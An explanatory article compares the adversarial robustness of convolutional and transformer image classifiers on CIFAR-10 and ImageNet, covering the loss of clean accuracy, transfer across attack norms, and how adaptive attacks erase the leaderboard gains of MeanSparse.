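In April 2026, the ten highest-ranked models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard all contained a WideResNet, a type of convolutional network. The best transformer, XCiT-L12, ranked 44th, with 57.58% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal trained it in 2022 without generated images. It did about as well as a WideResNet-70-16 trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, which scored 57.14%.

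The top classifiers on ImageNet have different designs from those that lead on small datasets. Reznik and colleagues checked the scores of four adversarially trained classifiers on the same 1,000 test images. Swin is a transformer that relates image patches to one another within small windows, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that uses some design features of transformers.

| Network | Type | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
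|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 45 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 87 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 198 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 197 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

These networks differ in size and training as well as design. ResNet-101 is the smallest, and it was trained on a shorter schedule with less varied images. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which are nearly equal in size, are only about two points apart.

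The choice of test images also affects these scores. On RobustBench's sample of 5,000 images, the same Swin-L network scores 59.6% and the same ConvNeXt-L scores 58.5%. The smaller sample was probably a little easier, so comparing scores from different ImageNet samples can be misleading when the differences between networks are small.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) made a more controlled comparison in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, training plain vision transformers and ConvNeXts on ImageNet. They also changed the stem, the part of a network that first processes the picture. A standard patch stem cuts the picture into separate squares and converts each one in a single step, while their convolutional stem uses several layers of convolutions. This small change noticeably improved robustness. ConvNeXt with the new stem was the most robust design in the l-infinity norm at several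 network sizes, so transformers are not always the most robust on ImageNet.

The amount of training data can reverse the order. Wang and colleagues trained both designs with the same two-stage method and tested them with 20-step PGD:

| Training pictures | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, medium-sized networks | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| With LAION-400M, large networks | 62.2% | 58.5% |

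ConvNeXt led by 1.7 points with ImageNet alone and trailed by 3.7 points with the web collection. The experiment changed both network size and data, so it cannot separate their effects. But there is similar evidence from CIFAR-10, where the vision transformer described earlier, trained on generated pictures, scored 74.97% under AutoAttack.

That score may now be the best on CIFAR-10. The top score in Bunzel's survey, 75.28%, belonged to a WideResNet with MeanSparse, but RobustBench reports that attacks which approximate the gradient of the MeanSparse step lower it to 73.10%. The same WideResNet without MeanSparse scores 73.71% and now ranks first on RobustBench. The transformer is not listed there, and an adaptive attack could lower its score too.

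WideResNets' advantage did not carry over to ImageNet, and it no longer looks secure even on CIFAR-10. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about how neighbouring pixels relate, so they may need more images to learn what a convolutional network gets from its design. This would explain why a small training set gives a misleading ranking of architectures even when every score is correct.

### Robustness still costs clean accuracy

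Tsipras and colleagues proved, for a simulated distribution, that high accuracy and high robustness can be incompatible. Robust models also lose clean accuracy on every real dataset in Bunzel's survey, including ImageNet. Whether they lose more on ImageNet than on the other datasets depends on what they are compared with.

| Comparison | CIFAR-10, l-infinity | ImageNet, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|
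| Ten most robust models against the best ordinary model | 5.85 points lower | 13.06 points lower |
| Ten most robust models against the median ordinary model | 5.05 points lower | 4.56 points lower |
| All robust models against ordinary networks of the same or similar design | 7.59 points lower | 8.52 points lower |

The ten most robust models average 93.65% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.94% on ImageNet, while the best ordinary models reach 99.5% and 91.0%. By this comparison, robustness seems to lower clean accuracy by more than twice as many percentage points on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

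Most of that difference comes from the ordinary models. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of them are close to perfect, and the median model without extra training data scores 98.7%. On ImageNet, the median is 82.5%, which is 8.5 points below the best, so a typical ordinary model is much closer to the robust models than to the best ordinary one. The comparison changes again when we count errors instead of accuracy. The ten most robust models make about 13 times as many errors as the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10, but only 2.5 times as many on ImageNet.

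The comparison by network design is the fairest of the three, because it removes much of the advantage of newer designs. Bunzel found an ordinary network of exactly the same design for each of the 30 ImageNet models. For more than half of the CIFAR-10 models he had to use a related design, but counting only the exact matches raises the CIFAR-10 gap only slightly, from 7.59 to 7.92 points. By this measure, the gap is almost the same on the two datasets. However, the ImageNet models had to withstand changes only half as large, so the ImageNet gap would probably be larger if the changes were the same size.

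Training on more data reduces the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness. AdvXL, which is not in Bunzel's survey, has a clean accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet, six points above the average of the survey's ten most robust models but 7.1 points below the best ordinary model. It is slightly above the median ordinary model, but that comparison favors AdvXL because it was trained on over a billion extra images. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-70-16 trained only on real images had a clean accuracy of 85.29%. A later version that also used 50 million generated images reached 93.25%, and its robust accuracy was 13.5 points higher.

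Clean and robust accuracy rose together on both datasets as training sets grew. Tsipras and colleagues proved that the two can conflict even with unlimited data, but if that conflict were the main reason robust training lowers clean accuracy, extra data should not have helped so much. Part of the loss on real pictures must come from limited training, although some conflict may remain with any amount of data.

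Combining networks can also recover some clean accuracy. Two entries near the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard mix the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust WideResNet-70-16. One of them, MixedNUTS, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. The WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images has 93.25% and 70.69%, so MixedNUTS gains about two points of clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy.

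### Robustness to one norm partly protects against others

On MNIST, robustness in one norm was a poor predictor of robustness in another. Mądry and colleagues' network resisted l-infinity attacks well but kept only 35% accuracy under l2 attacks with a budget of 1.5.

ImageNet networks trained against l-infinity attacks do better in other norms. Wang and colleagues compared several under AutoAttack, using the l-infinity norm, the l2 norm and the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values:

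$$\|\delta\|_1 = |\delta_1| + |\delta_2| + \dots + |\delta_n|$$

An l1 budget of 75 would let an attacker change 75 values from 0 to 1, or make smaller changes to more values. The training attacks for all the networks in the table used only the l-infinity norm.

| Network | Picture side in pixels | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, 2 | l1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 224 | 55.8% | 44.7% | 21.2% |
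| Swin-B | 224 | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 224 | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 224 | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 320 | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL, largest network | 336 in the last training stage | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

All of these networks keep most of their robustness when the attacker switches to the l2 norm, but they keep much less of it in the l1 norm. The l2 budget is not unusually small compared with the l-infinity one. At 224 by 224 pixels, an l-infinity change of 4/255 can have an l2 size of up to 6.1, so an l2 budget of 2 is about a third of the maximum. On MNIST, the l2 budget was only 18% of the maximum, yet the network failed on most digits.

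Much of this contrast probably comes from the thresholds that MNIST networks learn, which block l-infinity attacks far better than l2 ones. Thresholds help little with photographs, so an ImageNet network must resist attacks by some other means, which evidently gives some protection in other norms too.

Larger images make the l2 and l1 tests easier. When the images grew from 224 to 320 pixels per side, the ConvNeXt-L network with the convolutional stem gained only 1.7 points in the l-infinity norm, but 9.2 in the l2 norm and 11.6 in the l1 norm. This fits the theorem on enlarged digits, in which the equivalent l2 budget grows in proportion to the image's side length. The equivalent l1 budget would grow in proportion to the area. An l2 budget of 2 at 320 pixels is therefore equivalent to about 1.4 at 224, and an l1 budget of 75 to about 37.

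AdvXL's last training stage used 336-pixel images, so the fairest comparison is with the 320-pixel result. AdvXL leads that result by 11.6 points in the l-infinity norm, 14.2 in the l2 norm and 12.9 in the l1 norm. The improvement from larger networks and more data carried over fully to the l2 and l1 norms, which AdvXL did not use in training.

Singh and colleagues had found a similar effect from network design. Their changes to the stem and the training method helped even more against l1 and l2 attacks than against l-infinity ones. With the convolutional stem, ConvNeXt did best in the l-infinity norm, but the vision transformer did best in the unfamiliar l1 and l2 norms.

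The protection does not extend to every other kind of change, and a robust network can do worse than an ordinary one on changes it was not trained on. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 74.4% of 1,000 pictures in simulated heavy fog, while three networks with l-infinity robustness correctly labelled only 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an exception, as adversarial training does help on average across the standard set of simulated corruptions.

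*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports a similar limit in an ImageNet experiment. Three ResNet-50 networks trained on images overlaid with geometric patterns became robust to patterns with new shapes, sizes and angles, but not new colours. Whether robustness carries over to a new change seems to depend on how closely that change resembles those used in training.

### Do CIFAR-10 rankings predict ImageNet rankings?

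None of these studies trained the same methods on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and compared the rankings. Such a test would have to keep the network designs, the share of extra data and the strength of the attack as similar as possible across the two datasets. It would also need a fair number of methods, because two unrelated rankings of four methods have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly, compared with 1 in 720 for six methods.

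The public leaderboards are poor evidence of which findings carry over from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, because they mostly contain different models. WideResNets fill the top of the CIFAR-10 list, while Swin and ConvNeXt networks lead on ImageNet. The training data also differ. Bunzel counts 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 models as trained with extra data, but only one of the 30 ImageNet models. This count leaves out generated images, which RobustBench does not treat as extra data, though many leading CIFAR-10 models trained on millions of them.

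MeanSparse is one of the few methods with scores on three datasets. The table shows robust accuracy at the customary l-infinity budgets:

| Dataset and network | Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.7% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
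| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.6% | 62.12% | |

MeanSparse gains 1.0 to 2.5 points on every dataset when tested with AutoAttack alone. On the three networks also tested with an adaptive attack, the gain disappears and the network scores slightly lower than it did without the added step. The ImageNet gain of 2.5 points, which put MeanSparse at the top of Bunzel's ImageNet list, needs to be checked with an adaptive attack too. A weakness in the test can carry over from one dataset to another just as a real improvement can, so agreement between two leaderboards is convincing only if the attacks on both are strong.
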